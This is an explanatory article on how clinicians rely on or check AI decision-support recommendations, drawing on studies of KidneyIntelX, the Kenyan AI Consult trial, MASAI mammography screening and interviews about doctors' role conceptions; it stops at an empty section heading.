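# Average benefit or the individual patient: how clinicians use AI decision support

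## What AI decision support does and the two ways clinicians can use it

AI decision support is machine-learning software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment suggestion for a particular patient. This output is called the recommendation. The software derives its rules from the records of past patients, whereas older programs applied rules that experts had written. Current tools check mammograms for tumours, estimate the risk of kidney decline and comment on a clinician's notes during a consultation.

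A clinician still has to decide what to do with the recommendation. Broadly, they can either follow the tool because studies have shown that patients do better with it, or judge whether each recommendation suits the individual patient before acting. The choice is hardest when the tool is right more often than the clinician. Following it then helps the most patients on average, but it will still be wrong for some, and the clinician may suspect that the current patient is one of them.

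### From a blood sample to a decision

KidneyIntelX.dkd, a blood test from Renalytix, estimates how likely a person with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease is to lose much of their remaining kidney function within five years. The steps that follow come from the *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for KidneyIntelX.dkd* by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such tests.

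The doctor sends a blood sample to the company's laboratory, along with three results from the past year: urine albumin (a protein that leaks through damaged kidneys), a measure of average blood sugar, and blood urea nitrogen. The laboratory measures three proteins in the sample that are related to inflammation and kidney injury. Staff then type all six numbers into the software, which runs them through a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, such as whether the urea is above a certain level. Training picks the questions that best separated past patients, and the forest combines the answers of all its trees into one. The doctor gets back a report that gives a single level of low, moderate or high.

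To estimate the risk at each level, Renalytix ran the test on 657 stored samples from patients with up to five years of later records. It counted a patient as declining if the kidneys' filtration rate fell by at least 40% and stayed down. An estimated 5.9% of patients at the low level declined within five years, compared with 21.5% at the moderate level and 66.9% at the high level. Only 55 patients were in the high group, so the last figure is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 49.3% to 83.5%). By these estimates, about one in three patients with a high result will not decline that far, and about one in seventeen with a low result will. Measurement error adds a little more uncertainty. In the company's simulations, it changed about one in seven high results to moderate, but none to low.

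A doctor still has to decide what to do about a risk level. At Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system that used a related version of the test, the report also included a numerical score and a recommended care pathway, according to Mount Sinai's *From Bench to Bedside*. Medical Xpress' *Risk scoring improved clinical decisions and outcomes in high-risk patients* (2022) reported that 25% of the high-risk patients there received a new prescription for an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug that also protects the kidneys, compared with 7% of the low-risk patients. Some of the other high-risk patients may have already been taking the drug, and in other cases the doctor may have seen a reason against it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. For example, a doctor who sees a "high" result and a recommended pathway that includes the drug, but leaves the treatment unchanged,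 has overridden the tool.

### Accuracy and average benefit

The figures from the stored samples measure how accurately the test separates patients who will decline from those who will not, but not whether patients end up healthier because their doctors saw the result. Proof of benefit is evidence that a group of patients does better when clinicians use the tool than when they do not. The average benefit is the difference in outcomes per patient between those treated with the tool and those treated without it. For example, if 1,000 patients treated with a tool suffer 40 strokes and 1,000 similar patients treated without it suffer 50, the average benefit is 10 strokes avoided per 1,000 patients, or one percentage point.

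There is evidence that KidneyIntelX is accurate, but so far no proof that it benefits patients. The American insurer Anthem reviewed the studies in May 2026, nearly three years after the FDA authorised the test, and declined to treat it as medically necessary. Anthem's *Machine Learning Derived Probability Score for Rapid Kidney Function Decline* (2026) cites a study of 1,686 patients in which doctors changed treatments and made referrals after seeing the score, but blood pressure and kidney filtration stayed the same at every risk level over six months. An insurer has a financial reason to be hard to convince, and six months is a short time to judge a five-year forecast. More fundamentally, the study compared high-risk with low-risk patients who had all taken the test, and nobody can calculate an average benefit without a comparable group of untested patients.

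An accurate tool can fail to help at more than one point. Clinicians may not change what they do, as seems to have happened with a program that searched health records for signs of dementia. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a review of October 2026, describes a randomised trial in which the program alone led to no more diagnostic assessments or new diagnoses than usual care. Or the tool may change what clinicians find before anyone knows whether the change helps patients. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, cites a trial of more than 100,000 women in which radiologists with AI support detected about 30% more breast cancers than radiologists without it. That is a strong result, but it does not show whether the extra detection helps women live longer.

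The clearest example of better decisions without a demonstrated benefit to patients is a trial in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult, a tool in which a language model reads the clinician's notes and flags likely mistakes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without it at 16 clinics, and analysed results for 9,347 patients. Experts reviewed a sample of 2,000 consultations and judged both the diagnoses and the treatment plans appropriate more often when the officers had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high. But treatment had failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

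Those raw percentages are slightly worse for the AI group, but the comparison isn't fair because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from thirteen fewer to one more. So the average benefit may be small, or there may be none. Treatment failed in only about one patient in fifty, so there were few failures for a better treatment plan to prevent.

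Njeri, a clinical officer who uses AI Consult, told a reporter that she found an infant's heart defect after the tool prompted her to look again. "That child would have just gone home," she said (Michigan Public, 2026). Her story is consistent with the trial. An average offsets the benefit to such a child against any harm the tool did to other patients, then divides the result across all patients, including the thousands for whom it made no difference.

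### Relying and checking

Clinicians who take the relying approach follow a tool's recommendations without judging each one, because the proof of the tool's benefit is sound. In the checking approach, clinicians judge whether each recommendation is right for the patient before acting on it. Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding*. They found both attitudes among German medical students and called their holders "the one relying" and "the one controlling". Both groups want proof of benefit before anyone uses a tool, and both accept that medicine cannot avoid every error. They also both want to cause the least harm, but disagree about how a clinician achieves that.

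If a large trial showed that patients do better when their doctors have the kidney test, a relying doctor would start the recommended treatment for a patient with a high result. The doctor would still check that the patient belongs to the group the test is meant for. The label excludes some people, such as those known to have a very high blood level of rheumatoid factor, an antibody that interferes with the measurement. But once the doctor had confirmed that the patient belongs to the group, they would not reconsider the treatment based on their own impression of the case.

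A checking doctor would also consider the patient's blood pressure, which is not among the six numbers but which kidney specialists associate with faster decline. They might wonder whether last spring's urine result was typical of this patient, or whether the patient could tolerate the drug. Under the current label, doctors are always to interpret the result together with the patient's history and their own assessment, which means checking it. Until someone proves a benefit from using this test, doctors have no basis for relying on it.

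### The two errors

A clinician can make a mistake by following an AI recommendation that is wrong for the patient or by overriding one that is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a wrong recommendation because a machine made it, can lead to the first mistake. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate than one's own judgement, can lead to the second. Clinicians can also make either mistake for other reasons, such as haste.

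The Kenyan trial suggests how common the second error can be. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, its most serious warnings, and rated 918 as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers did not act on 232 of the 1,000. At most 82 of those were neutral, unsafe or inappropriate, so at least 150 were safe and appropriate.

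If the clinicians had trusted the tool more, they would have accepted more of its correct recommendations, but also more of its wrong ones. A clinician who could tell the two apart would neither reject correct recommendations nor accept wrong ones. Without that ability, clinicians can only adjust their general level of suspicion, and more suspicion leads them to reject more recommendations of both kinds.

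Studies show that clinicians can trust AI tools too little or too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust in a tool collapsed after they saw it make a mistake, even though it was performing as well as expected. A clinician who reacts this way is more likely to reject the tool's next recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. Conversely, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, points out that clinicians who regard a system as authoritative can change correct decisions to incorrect ones.

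*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 121 telehealth providers predicted whether patients with sore throats had a streptococcal infection. They used either AI advice, which the experimenters had made sure was always correct, or the Centor score, a familiar checklist that adds up points for signs such as fever. Providers predicted better with the AI but trusted it less than the checklist. In cases without the infection, they also asked for more confirmatory tests when they used the AI. The average rate was 0.30 with the Centor score and 0.45 or 0.51 with the AI, depending on the kind of explanation that came with the advice. The extra tests could not have exposed any AI mistakes because there were none, but the same habit would have caught some errors if the tool had sometimes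 been wrong.

### An older conflict

Doctors faced this choice long before machine learning. A drug trial shows that patients who take the drug do better as a group, but the doctor must decide about one person who may differ from the people in the trial. Guidelines raise the same difficulty because they are written for the typical case. Funer and colleagues call the conflict well known and not specific to AI.

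Risk scores are the tools most similar to today's AI decision support. The standard scheme for kidney disease, from the international guideline body KDIGO, sorts patients mainly by filtration rate and urinary albumin. In a 2020 study that Anthem summarises, only 40% of the patients rated high-risk by the KDIGO scheme went on to decline, compared with 62% of those rated high-risk by KidneyIntelX. Doctors who followed the older scheme were therefore treating even more people for a decline that would not have happened.

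AI makes the conflict sharper, partly because the tools have become so good. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of real emergency cases at a Boston hospital, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an early version of the study, that other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing whether a person or the model had produced them, and mostly could not tell. The model's lead was widest when patients arrived, when there was least information, and had narrowed by the time they were admitted. The comparison tested diagnosis from records, but much of emergency medicine is deciding what to do first and where to send the patient.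 However, the model dates from December 2024, and its successors are stronger. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft presented a diagnostic tool in October 2026 that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

A doctor who disagreed with an older score could usually assume that they knew more about the case than the score reflected. That assumption is much less safe when the tool is better at the task than the doctor, because the disagreement may just as well mean that the doctor has missed something.

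The reasoning of the newer tools is also hard to inspect. A doctor can redo a Centor score in their head, notice that one of the points came from a fever with another obvious cause, and discount it. Nobody can do this with a random forest, because its result depends on many decision trees at once. A language model can write out reasons for its diagnosis, but *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists such rationales among the methods that tend to make a system look more interpretable than it is. A doctor who doubts a high result from the kidney test can repeat the measurements and look for facts the test leaves out, but cannot check the calculation for a step that does not fit the patient.

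## How clinicians' view of their role leads them to rely or to check

Doctors who look for facts that a tool has left out usually do so because they see it as part of their job. Others may feel that they have done their job by choosing a tool with proven benefit. These doctors differ in their role conception, which is a clinician's view of what the job consists of and what they must answer for. According to Funer and colleagues, such differences explain why people who want the same evidence about a tool still disagree about how to use it.

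Most of the evidence for this idea comes from interviews, which are good for learning clinicians' reasons but a poor guide to how many clinicians share them or what clinicians do on a busy ward.

### Fifteen interviews with medical students

In June and July 2021, Funer and colleagues interviewed 15 medical students from one German university by video call, for about 56 minutes each. The eight women and seven men were in their fourth or fifth year and had worked full-time in hospitals for at least five months. The researchers chose students partly because they will use AI throughout their careers and partly because the constraints of daily practice had not yet weakened their ideals of what a doctor should be.

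Each student discussed two imaginary tools. One guided surgeons during abdominal operations, for example by suggesting where to cut. The other was an app that predicted the course of a patient's chronic kidney disease and helped plan treatment. The interviewer asked for the students' first reactions, then asked about topics such as what patients should know and which skills future doctors will need.

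The researchers identified two types of argument in the interviews, without having asked the students to choose between relying and checking. They started with some categories from the literature, added others as they read the transcripts, and settled disagreements by discussion. They then examined each interview as a whole to see which premises a student used to justify which demands. Two patterns of justification recurred, and the researchers built a type from each. Each type combines statements from several students, so no single student has to hold the whole argument.

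### From role to required understanding

Both types require proof that the tool is beneficial. The students wanted evidence that doctors who use the tool make correct decisions more often than average specialists who do not, or that patients have fewer complications. Some wanted researchers to repeat the evaluation regularly, because the way people work with a tool can change over time. Both types also believe that the doctor must tell the patient about the tool's advantages and risks.

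The arguments differ over what the doctor's role is. Funer and colleagues use the term "systemic trustee" for a doctor who relies on a tool because they trust the system of studies and approvals behind it. On this view, the doctor's role is to use whatever causes the least harm according to the evidence, so the doctor has a duty to follow a tool that makes fewer mistakes than they do. A bad outcome then does not show that the doctor acted wrongly. One student said that using the tool would still have been "the most rational thing to do" even if the patient ended up worse off. The doctor is not accountable for harm from a wrong recommendation, as long as the patient knew about the risk beforehand. The doctor also does not need to know how the tool produces its recommendations, because they do not judge them individually.

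The type of doctor who checks is the "individual expert", who sees protecting each patient from errors, including the tool's, as a personal task. On this view, the doctor has a duty to question every recommendation and consider what the tool may have missed. One student remarked that a patient's account is sometimes trickier than anything a doctor can type into a program. The doctor is also personally at fault for letting through an error that a proper review would have caught. Students who argued this way thought that nobody can control a tool without some idea of how it works inside, so they asked for much more knowledge.

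| | Systemic trustee (relying) | Individual expert (checking) |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Uses the tool that causes the least harm across patients | Uses the tool and catches its errors for each patient |
| Duty | Follow a tool that has proof of benefit | Judge whether each recommendation fits the patient |
| Accountability | None for the tool's errors, if evidence supported its use and the patient knew the risks | Answers for errors that a proper review would have caught |
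| Required understanding | The tool's advantages and risks, and the process by which experts approved it | The same, plus the basics of machine learning, the limits of the data and how the tool reached this recommendation; for some students, enough experience to decide without it |

Some of these steps depend on facts that the students could not have known. In the argument for relying on the tool, the step from "the tool is better on average" to "I should follow it each time" holds only if doctors cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. The argument for checking works only if they can, and if understanding the tool helps them do so. Funer and colleagues acknowledge that checking might lead to more errors overall.

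The students disagreed about responsibility as well as about those facts, so even a good study of the facts might not settle their disagreement. A doctor could accept that checking makes patients slightly worse off on average and still feel unable to pass on a recommendation they had not examined. Funer and colleagues do not report how the students who favored checking would have responded to such evidence, so it is hard to say how much their view depends on believing that checking works.

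The checking students also wanted doctors to consider a patient's personality, values and life situation. The relying students did not mention these, and Funer and colleagues could not tell whether those students thought software could take such things into account or thought them less important. The omission may matter little in practice, because a doctor could accept a tool's estimate of kidney risk without question and still ask whether the patient wants to take another tablet every day.

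The researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses, and its findings call for caution because the students came from a single university, had little or no experience with such tools, and were discussing imaginary cases. The researchers don't report how many students belonged to each type, and a count from such a sample would be weak evidence about doctors in general. Some students combined the two ways of reasoning. The student who said that doctors must give up the idea of never making mistakes, which supports relying, also called it malpractice to trust the machine blindly. The description of the relying type depends heavily on one articulate student, who supplied five of the seven quotations that illustrate it.

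### What practising clinicians say

Practising doctors also tend to agree on the need for evidence but disagree on other questions about AI. Of the 303 German hospital physicians who answered the survey in *Future Medical Artificial Intelligence Application Requirements and Expectations of Physicians* (2021), 91% wanted a scientific evaluation before an AI system is introduced. The respondents split almost evenly on who is responsible for AI decisions and on whether it matters that nobody can follow an algorithm's logic. This pattern fits the two types, but it would be much more convincing if the same doctors took the matching side on both questions.

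The closest match to the students' two positions comes from primary care in England. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues, in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), interviewed 20 general practitioners (GPs), nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians about a planned tool for patients with several long-term conditions. The test case was choosing an antidepressant for a woman who already took other medicines. One GP said he would assume the tool had been through proper clinical governance and would not double-check it, because checking would "do away with the value of it". A trainee GP said she would check for herself, because relying on the tool would make her practice lazy and she could not know how up to date it was.

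Most of the others were closer to the trainee, and 16 of the 20 wanted an experienced clinician and an informed patient to oversee any decision. Eleven said they would be comfortable trusting the tool if it suggested something familiar. This is a weak form of trust, because doctors who follow only the recommendations they would have chosen anyway gain reassurance but don't change the patient's treatment.

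Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 British clinicians who read electrocardiograms (ECGs), the recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not trust the automatic interpretations from current ECG machines, and several had learned in training to ignore them. One junior doctor remembered being terrified when a machine reported a serious heart attack that the doctor could not see in the trace. But most said they would not necessarily need to know how a future AI reached a decision, as long as it was highly accurate. An emergency doctor wanted to know less, because there was already too much to take in. Others pointed out that experienced colleagues also read ECGs partly by instinct.

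These clinicians still held that a doctor, not a computer, is responsible for what happens to the patient. They had therefore kept the individual expert's accountability but given up the demand for understanding. Participants in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small study from July 2026, took a similar position. All of them rejected AI as a replacement for the physician as decision-maker, but only a few stressed that physicians should understand how it reaches its conclusions.

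The combination makes sense if checking an answer is different from checking the reasoning behind it. A cardiologist can read the trace and compare conclusions without knowing anything about the software. A doctor can't check a five-year forecast of kidney decline that way, and so has more reason to ask how the tool arrived at it. Doctors may also want reasons only when they disagree with the tool. The physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025) were most interested in an AI's reasoning when it differed from their own assessment.

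An earlier Belgian study gives the best support for the idea that doctors start from a view of their role. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, asked 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital to think aloud while they sorted 30 statements about what an imaginary support system might do. The physicians mostly began by assuming, often without saying so, that a certain task belonged to the doctor or to the machine, and then judged each proposal by whether it respected that division. They almost never appealed explicitly to ethical principles such as fairness or patient autonomy.

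Physicians' view of their role also looks less principled in the Belgian interviews than it did in Germany. Physicians tended to see their own work as the part no machine could do. One surgeon expected AI to take over diagnosis and the choice of therapy but thought automating surgery was impossible. Many wanted to keep the final responsibility, and some gave no reason beyond wanting to stay in control. However, many also preferred a system they could overrule only by entering a good reason, which would limit that control considerably.

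One of the Belgian arguments for overriding a tool is based on the doctor's experience, not on distrust. The tool may recommend the treatment with the best research behind it when the doctor on duty has much more practice with another, and the patient could do better with the one the doctor knows well. A systemic trustee might also accept this argument, because the evidence for the recommended treatment came from doctors who knew how to perform it.

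### How views change with the patient and the clinician's position

Clinicians' trust in AI varies with the patient's condition, so their view of their role is not all that decides whether they rely or check. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, studied 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. For stable patients on a ward, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations, compared with 47% for patients who were getting worse and 44% for those in intensive care. An emergency physician described the right attitude as "trust, but verify", and a nurse who trusted AI only "50%" said she still went through the reasoning herself.

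The severity of the illness may be only part of the explanation. Darla and colleagues took five of the clinicians through an imaginary case of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians were sceptical about AI help with routine steps, such as the first fluids and antibiotics, and more open to it for harder decisions, such as which drug to use to raise the blood pressure. The sample is very small, but the answers suggest that clinicians want advice where they are unsure, even when the patient is very ill.

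A clinician's position in the hospital also matters. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals. A senior oncology nurse said she would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it, because she could not evaluate an algorithm herself. Her view is very close to that of the systemic trustee. The physicians talked more about their own responsibility for the diagnosis, and a senior cardiologist first wanted proof that a tool worked on local patients. A doctor in his second year of practice was more enthusiastic and compared AI to having "a silent supervisor".

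The German students argued that following AI is the right thing to do when it is the better decision-maker, whereas the nurse said she relied on it because she had no means of judging it. Given the training or the authority, someone in her position might start to check. A consultant surgeon in the same study had a related worry about junior doctors. If AI gives a wrong answer confidently, they may not feel able to question it, whatever they believe their job to be.

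Clinicians can also trust AI and still want humans to oversee it. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), 165 of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia said they trusted AI recommendations, and 128 said AI will always require human oversight, so at least 92 said both. These views are compatible, since people often trust a colleague and still want a second signature on a prescription. Asking doctors whether they trust AI therefore cannot show which of them rely on it and which check it.

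These studies suggest that most practising clinicians favour checking. They do not show that most would reject relying on decision support, because almost nobody in them was discussing a real tool with proof of benefit. The British doctors distrusted ECG software they had seen fail, and the mock alerts at Emory came from a tool still in a trial. A systemic trustee would check those tools too. A fair test would be to ask clinicians about a tool that had already improved patients' outcomes in a large trial. The GP who declined to double-check had assumed something similar about the tool.

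### Professional identity threat

Some of the insistence on checking might have little to do with patients. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues noticed that the physicians in their study became more emotional and used less formal language when they imagined AI taking over their core tasks. Several would not have wanted this even if the AI performed perfectly. The researchers argue that many doctors regard medicine as a vocation, so automation threatens their self-image as well as their income.

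Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, measured this kind of threat in 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany. Participants rated six statements from 1 to 5, for example that AI would reduce their confidence in their own skills or make medical expertise less special. The average rating was 3.13, close to the midpoint.

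The researchers had predicted that people who expected more improvements from AI would feel less threatened, but the association was weak enough to be due to chance (standardised coefficient -0.14, p = 0.11). People who considered AI important across many areas of medicine did not feel noticeably less threatened either (correlation -0.09). If these results hold up, persuading doctors that a tool works well may do little to ease their worries about what it means for their profession.

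Students felt about 0.7 standard deviations more threatened than clinicians, although the two groups had similar expectations of AI. This is another reason not to assume that experienced doctors share the views of the students Funer and colleagues studied.

Moldt and colleagues then gave each of 68 other clinicians one of three scenarios. In the first, an intensive care tool recommended a treatment that departed from the guidelines. In the second, emergency staff disagreed with a tool under time pressure. The third involved a cancer patient and a personalised recommendation outside the guidelines. Clinicians given the emergency scenario agreed less strongly with statements about explainability (an average of 3.92 out of 5) than those given the intensive care scenario (4.47) or the cancer scenario (4.54). Ratings of trustworthiness and responsibility did not differ detectably between scenarios.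 But with only 21 to 24 people per scenario, the study could detect only large differences, and the three statements about responsibility did not consistently measure the same thing.

The clinicians also rated statements that set one value against another. Like the individual expert, they tended to agree with putting explanation before trust (averages from 3.57 to 4.00) and to disagree with the reverse (2.42 to 2.65). But all of them were taking a course in teaching medicine, and people who choose such a course may care more about explanations than their colleagues do.

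### An argument from the nature of professional work

In *The ethics of machine learning-based clinical decision support*, Heyen and Salloch (2021) defend checking with an argument that does not depend on how doctors feel about AI. They base it on professionalisation theory, a sociological account of what professionals do for people who cannot solve a problem alone. Salloch also worked on the later student interviews.

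In the version they use, which the sociologist Ulrich Oevermann developed, medical work has five features. The first two are that the patient has a concern and that the doctor deals with that concern rather than a problem that seems more interesting. The other three each contain a tension. The doctor helps without patronising the patient, who depends on the doctor but must remain free to decide. The doctor takes an interest in the whole person without becoming a friend, and may need to know intimate details but only for medical purposes. The doctor also applies general expertise to a particular patient, who is both an example of something general, such as diabetic kidney disease, and a person whose situation is unlike anyone else's. According to the theory, a professional has to consider both sides of each tension, and someone who ignores one side is no longer acting professionally.

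AI decision support most directly affects the last tension, between general knowledge and the particular case, because it adds to the general knowledge. A doctor who follows it out of habit and ignores facts that the software could not include neglects the particular case. Heyen and Salloch therefore conclude that the more routine a tool becomes, the more carefully the doctor should ask whether its output is valid for this patient. Their example is an operation whose timing should depend on the patient's job or family situation. Routine use also makes the patient more dependent on the tool, so the doctor should explain its shortcomings and point out other reasonable options.

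This conclusion runs against the usual practice with equipment, which people check less as they gain experience. However, it does not justify ignoring the tool. Heyen and Salloch also warn against the opposite mistake of getting lost in the details of a case and failing to relate them to general knowledge. They say that the less certain it is that a tool matches or exceeds a doctor's own knowledge, the less the doctor should rely on it, which allows more reliance on a tool that has proved itself.

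A systemic trustee could accept much of this. A doctor can choose a date for surgery with the patient without questioning the tool's estimate of the surgical risk. The argument also depends on which facts a tool can take into account, and Heyen and Salloch accept that software may handle some of the particulars. The Kenyan tool AI Consult already reads the clinician's own notes, which can mention a patient's work or family. Most importantly, the theory describes what it means to act as a professional, and outcome data would be needed to show whether patients are healthier when doctors act this way.

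### Do role conceptions predict overrides?

None of these studies shows that clinicians' view of their role predicts how often they override a tool. Most recorded what people said about imaginary tools or mock alerts, and Moldt and colleagues did not measure overrides.

An earlier study from Berlin comes closest to observing how clinicians behave. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 physicians with experience in kidney transplant care after they had tried a working tool that predicted whether a patient would reject or lose the transplanted kidney within 90 days. In internal tests, the tool ranked patients by risk better than the physicians did, but the physicians' predictions did not improve when they could see its output.

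Some of the physicians started from the tool's prediction and then looked for evidence that confirmed or contradicted it. Many preferred to check in the opposite order, forming their own opinion before consulting the tool, and one explained that she would otherwise become lazy in her thinking. When the tool disagreed with them, most saw a reason to question their own judgement. But some simply returned to their first opinion if they could not understand the difference, and one ignored predictions that she found "completely absurd". A more accurate tool has the most to offer when it disagrees with the physician, but that is also when a serious error by the tool would show up.

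The physicians in this experiment used a tool with no proven benefit, so they had good reason to be careful however they saw their role. They were also interviewed afterwards, and the experiment may have influenced what they said about their work. A proper test would record how clinicians see their role before giving them a tool with proven benefit, then count how many right and wrong recommendations each person overrode. If Funer and colleagues are right, the systemic trustees should override fewer of both.

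The link between how clinicians see their role and whether they check recommendations could still turn out to be weak. The GPs in Cooper and colleagues' study described ten-minute consultations with patients who had dozens of entries on their problem lists. A doctor who believes in checking every recommendation may not have time to.

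## What proof of average benefit shows, and what it leaves open for one patient

Clinicians who rely on a tool and those who check it both want proof that it benefits patients, but much of the evidence for AI decision support doesn't prove this. Even a large trial with a clear result can leave a doctor unsure whether the tool will benefit the next patient.

### From stored records to patient outcomes

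Developers usually test a program on stored records first. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran a program on old screening mammograms from 429 women in southern Sweden who later had an interval cancer, a breast cancer found between two screening rounds. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and two radiologists judged whether it had located the cancer. A study like this is quick, puts no patient at risk and can reveal cancers that the first radiologists overlooked. But because every woman in this study developed cancer, it could not show how often the program would raise a false alarm about a healthy woman.

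In a reader study, clinicians judge test cases with and without the tool. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Half of them could use a language model as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the model alone scored 92%, so the physicians who could use it had access to better answers but scored only slightly higher than those who could not.

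Randomised trials in real care come closer to measuring patients' health, but many measure something that is only associated with it. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. The gain was mostly in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure how many people later developed bowel cancer.

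### The MASAI mammography trial

The trial of more than 100,000 women that Topol cites is MASAI, which compared standard and AI-supported mammogram reading in the Swedish screening programme. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the program helped them find suspicious areas. This reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The researchers analysed 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

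The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Under the protocol, the AI method counted as no worse if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so the method met that criterion, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

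Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. For every 10,000 women, that is 14 more cancers found at screening but only about two fewer diagnosed in the following two years. Some of the other twelve would probably have appeared later, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating a woman for such a cancer harms her. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

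The trial's sensitivity figure, the share of all cancers that screening found, has the same weakness. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. The types of interval cancer are more reassuring. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 compared with 89), fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread further (38 compared with 48), and fewer of the subtypes that tend to be more aggressive (43 compared with 59). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not come with more false alarms.

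These results come from one country, a single screening round and version 1.7 of the software. AJMC (2026) noted that less experienced radiologists might get different results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version scored 93.5% of the cancers found at screening as 10, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. A clinic that updates the software will therefore send a somewhat different set of women to a second radiologist, a change that may well be an improvement but that MASAI did not test.

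### Trials that counted deaths

The best evidence that AI decision support can save lives comes from a trial in Taiwan. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a program that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of death. They randomly assigned 15,965 patients of 39 physicians to have the program's warnings on or off. When warnings were on, the program alerted the physician if a patient's risk score exceeded those of 95% of people in earlier data. About a tenth of patients in emergency departments and hospital wards score that high.

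Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The average benefit was seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). Several of the researchers may profit from sales of the program, and they do not know exactly how the warnings prevented deaths, although flagged patients received more intensive care. The 2026 review of AI in internal medicine found no other randomised trial in which lower mortality was the main result.

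A similar tool had no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a trial of a program that reads ECGs for signs that the heart is pumping too little blood. Among hospital inpatients, 4.3% died with the tool in use and 4.5% without it, and the hazard ratio was 1.00. Deaths were only a secondary outcome, and they may not have changed because physicians ordered a heart ultrasound, the test that would confirm the problem, about as often with the tool (17.1% of patients) as without it (17.3%).

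A tool for suspected heart attacks did not help patients either. According to Healio (2024), Derek Chew and colleagues randomly assigned 12 hospitals to use it in their emergency departments or continue usual care. Among 3,029 patients, the tool did not lower the combined risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack and unplanned readmission for heart problems.

Results are better for a system that classifies the cause of a stroke from brain images and recommends treatment. In a trial of 21,603 patients at 77 Chinese hospitals, those whose doctors had the system suffered fewer new strokes and other vascular events, NR Times reported in *AI tool improves stroke care and outcomes, study finds*. Results differ between tools, and a trial of one ECG program doesn't show that another works, so a doctor has to ask for proof about the particular tool.

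### What a trial tests when clinicians can override

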